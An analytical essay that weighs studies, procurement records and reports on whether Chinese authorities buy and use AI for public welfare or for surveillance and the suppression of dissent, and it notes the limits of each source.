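Purchases and results are a better guide than definitions to whether Chinese officials use AI to serve the public or to control it. If the welfare reading is right, AI should have reached clinics, schools and care homes, and left patients, pupils and elderly people measurably better off. If the surveillance reading is right, police and "stability" offices should be major buyers of AI, and should use it against dissent as well as crime. Both readings can be true, because a government can buy AI for both purposes, sometimes in a single system.

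### Unrest and purchases of facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether Chinese officials buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. The economists counted 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They compared unrest and purchases in each prefecture (a city and its surrounding area), quarter by quarter.

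When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures usually vary, public-security purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

Some other local change might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also examined unrest that they could trace to the weather. They predicted it from local conditions such as thunder and rain, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. This unrest had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

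Testing whether the technology works is harder, because agencies buy more of it where unrest is common. The economists asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where agencies already owned more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × AI + *c* × (weather × AI)

A negative *c* means that AI weakens the effect of the weather. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. On a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell from 0.91 to 0.34. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made a clear difference.

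The result on purchases is stronger than the one on suppression. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the estimate for AI alone meets only the loosest common threshold for statistical significance. In average weather, prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest, perhaps because agencies bought them where trouble was growing. The "public security" category also includes smart-city and urban-management offices, so some contracts may have had little to do with protest. Beraja and colleagues infer political motives from the timing of purchases, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

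### What officials asked to buy

Procurement notices show more directly what officials wanted. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, analysed some 76,000 notices for surveillance equipment and services from 2004 to May 2020. According to its *Key Takeaways*, the number of notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment. Sharp Eyes, the video project that Chen Yixin later linked to "smart governance", accounted for more than 14 billion yuan ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020.

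Some buyers stated political aims. Several notices contain the same warning that people "can cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". In Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong province, the office for petitions and "stability maintenance" planned 300 facial-recognition cameras in 2019. Officials chose places people visit for everyday needs, including grocery shops, kindergartens, bus stations and cinemas. A document outlining the town's purchases promised a "breakthrough in addressing the difficult problem of how to control people".

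The notices are weaker evidence of what the equipment could do. ChinaFile couldn't report first-hand in China, and it found a fragmented system with gaps between agencies, projects and technologies. When Chongxin county in Gansu province asked for nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. ChinaFile also selected the notices for their connection to surveillance, so they can't show whether China spent more on surveillance than on welfare.

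### Protest, courts and censorship

Police and stability offices were major buyers. The other half of the test is whether they use the technology against dissent, and ASPI describes cases in which they did. In late 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns. By then police had facial-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases. They traced even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. In Xinjiang, police used software for mass surveillance of Uyghurs and had orders to follow it without question, though early versions wrongly marked some people as "high risk".

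The courts are a less clear case. Shanghai's 206 System, developed by the company iFlyTek, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether evidence is complete, which could protect defendants. It also rates how dangerous a suspect is to society and advises on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on matters such as arrest and bail drew on more than fifty variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but didn't fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy.

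China's online censors now rely heavily on AI to find and delete banned material. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute tested how AI models respond to 200 politically sensitive images and found signs of censorship in several Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen when an American company hosted it.

ASPI chose to study the fields that reveal most about political control, so its cases don't show what Chinese AI is typically used for. ASPI also warns that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and it didn't check their claims in detail. The evidence from the 2022 protests is stronger than the sales material because it concerns what police did to people.

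### Whether surveillance still depends on people

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that surveillance in China depends more on people than on machines. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) quotes him crediting millions of informers and spies, many unpaid, with the Party's success in suppressing dissent. Pei says the system needs so many people partly because the Party would rather have several rival security agencies than depend on one. Grid management also relies on workers knowing residents personally. ChinaFile quotes a former mayor of Guangzhou who said in 2016 that a worker responsible for 200 families could know every member within six months.

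People remained important in online censorship too. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analyses some 3,100 notices for software that monitors public opinion, and concludes that officials wanted the software to help human censors, not replace them. ASPI reviewed more than 100 recent job advertisements, which suggest that companies still need people to judge satire and coded speech.

Weber agrees with Pei about the past but thinks AI is filling the gaps. He points to drones that can follow protesters and to a humanoid robot that police in Hangzhou introduced in March 2025. Much of his argument is about the future, however, including a hypothetical scenario in which one AI system identifies protesters, restricts their travel and assigns them indoctrination sessions. He also says police robots may identify suspicious behaviour but may not arrest anyone.

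The evidence of change is firmer in more routine work. Olcott (2026) reviewed 12 local tenders in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, published in the Financial Times. The latest systems let officers search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat, instead of watching hours of video. Other software sends an alert when a crowd forms. Budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, which suggests that officials were adding AI to old networks more often than replacing them. Pei told her that the older system was reactive and poor at working out the intentions of people the police weren't already watching.

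Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits. AI therefore seems to have taken over some patrolling and video-watching, but these findings are not evidence that it has replaced informers or officers who visit people's homes.

The technology has also failed to stop some large gatherings. Besides the 2022 protests, Weber cites the tens of thousands of students who cycled to Kaifeng by night in 2024. Their numbers shocked the authorities despite weeks of monitoring. Mei's report for the research organisation RAND, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), finds the Party relying increasingly on AI for internal security and warns of new vulnerabilities. Pei's argument still holds for informers and personal intimidation, but work from 2025 and 2026 has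 weakened it for searching footage and finding people.

### What would count as a welfare result

A fair test of the welfare reading would compare similar clinics, schools or care homes with and without a particular AI system, using outcomes that matter to the people they serve, such as missed diagnoses, exam results or falls. Research on surveillance can't supply this evidence, but that doesn't mean AI failed in clinics. Beraja and colleagues recorded AI contracts with hospitals and schools, which shows that welfare institutions were also buying AI, but the researchers didn't study whether patients or pupils benefited.

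Official crime figures don't meet this standard. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of growing public safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. We can't tell how much of this national fall came from AI rather than from changes in the economy, in other police work or in how officers record crime. Figures on speed are also incomplete evidence of a benefit. According to ASPI, a system in Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50% to 70%, but that figure doesn't show whether their decisions became fairer.

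Lists of planned uses give a better idea of what ordinary departments want. *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration*, published by the south-eastern city of Xiamen in March 2025 and translated by CSET, lists 110 proposed uses of AI from 16 city departments and 18 district ones. Most are innocuous, such as catching mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments. Several, mainly from the districts, involve surveillance or predictive policing, including AI for Sharp Eyes cameras. The list supports the welfare reading's claim that much government AI has nothing to do with police, but it contains proposals, not results.

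Residents have mixed opinions of facial recognition. In a 2019 online survey by a Beijing research centre, reported by ChinaFile, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that it had made places such as public transport and school campuses safer. However, 80% worried about poor data security and 57% about someone tracking their movements. People chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent the public, and feeling safer doesn't prove that crime fell. Still, the survey is evidence that some residents, not only officials, see benefits in these systems.

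Anyone who claims that AI has improved Chinese health care, schooling or elder care should therefore cite a trial or comparison of the particular system, not just a plan, a purchase or a count of users.

### One platform for traffic, emergencies and policing

The two readings are hardest to separate in a "city brain", a platform that brings together a city's cameras, sensors and records. Shanghai's Pudong district launched one in 2018. ASPI reports that it tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, visitor numbers in parks and breaches of waste rules. By 2021, Western media were reporting that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras.

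The platform has three levels, with small neighbourhood and village platforms at the bottom, township platforms in the middle, and the district centre at the top. A 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, shows what the middle level does. The town already had about 2,300 video sources and other equipment such as water-quality monitors. It wanted software to analyse the video, find illegally parked cars and unlicensed street sellers, and help officials enforce the rules without visiting the site. The software also had to monitor crowds in real time and trigger alarms, which the town could send to the district.

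The document doesn't specify what kind of crowd should set off an alarm, so it could be a protest or a dangerous crush at a station.

Police were involved in the system early on. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with them. A Party-owned newspaper reported that year that the district had "upgraded" an earlier "Public Security Brain", which used more than 700,000 sensors and detectors and aimed to prevent crime. ASPI treats that earlier system as a possible origin of the City Brain. In Hangzhou, the police version of the city's platform matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, according to the police ministry's newspaper.

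The civilian benefits are also plausible. Olcott reports that China's camera networks have improved road safety and the response to fires and floods, and that newer systems can alert police to someone lingering by a bridge who may be suicidal. According to Weber, Hangzhou's platform also offers residents a chatbot for questions about public services.

Officials now want to extend such platforms beyond single cities, under the name "one-screen governance". Weber describes data-sharing across two regions, around Beijing and Shanghai, that together hold more than a fifth of China's population. Senior leaders could then see events directly, without relying on local officials who might hide a riot or an industrial accident.

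Some police forces openly describe their networks as serving both purposes. In November 2026, Hong Kong police activated facial recognition across their SmartView cameras. Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, reports that the police named crime, public order, national security and the search for missing children among its uses. They promised to keep personal data for no more than six months and to have officers review every match. Hong Kong has its own legal system, so these promises are not evidence of mainland practice.

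Records of who searched a city platform's footage, why, and what happened to the people they found would be much better evidence of the platform's purpose than a count of its cameras, which can't settle the question.

### What the speech could have caused

Many of these projects began before Xi spoke on 31 October 2018:

- **2011:** the government launched Skynet, a national project to install cameras in major public places.
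- **2015:** nine Party and government bodies called for a connected video network to fight crime and protect "social stability", the policy behind Sharp Eyes.
- **2017:** the Party's law-enforcement commission told Shanghai to develop what became the 206 System. The State Council issued its AI plan in July.
- **August 2018:** police in a city in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

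Purchases rose after the speech. Among the contract awards that ChinaFile analysed, about 350 mentioned the "human face" in 2018 and 470 in 2019. But only one did in 2009, so the number was already growing fast, and most of 2018 had passed before Xi spoke. To attribute the increase to the speech, a researcher would need to show that purchases rose faster than expected from the earlier trend, and that nothing else explained the change.

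A ministry plan or local tender that cited the speech would be more direct evidence. Officials sometimes cite such speeches, as two agencies did with Xi's 2019 remarks on blockchain. But a citation might only show that officials used Xi's words to justify something they already intended to buy.

The known instructions for several of the systems above came from sources other than Xi's speech. The Supreme People's Court told all courts in 2022 to develop AI systems by 2025. Olcott traces the recent camera upgrades to a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong. Xiamen's notice cites the national strategy of combining AI with the real economy. Xi's speech may have influenced some of these decisions indirectly, but the dates alone can't show that it did. Likewise, the fact that a hospital bought an AI system after 2018 doesn't show that the speech led to the purchase.
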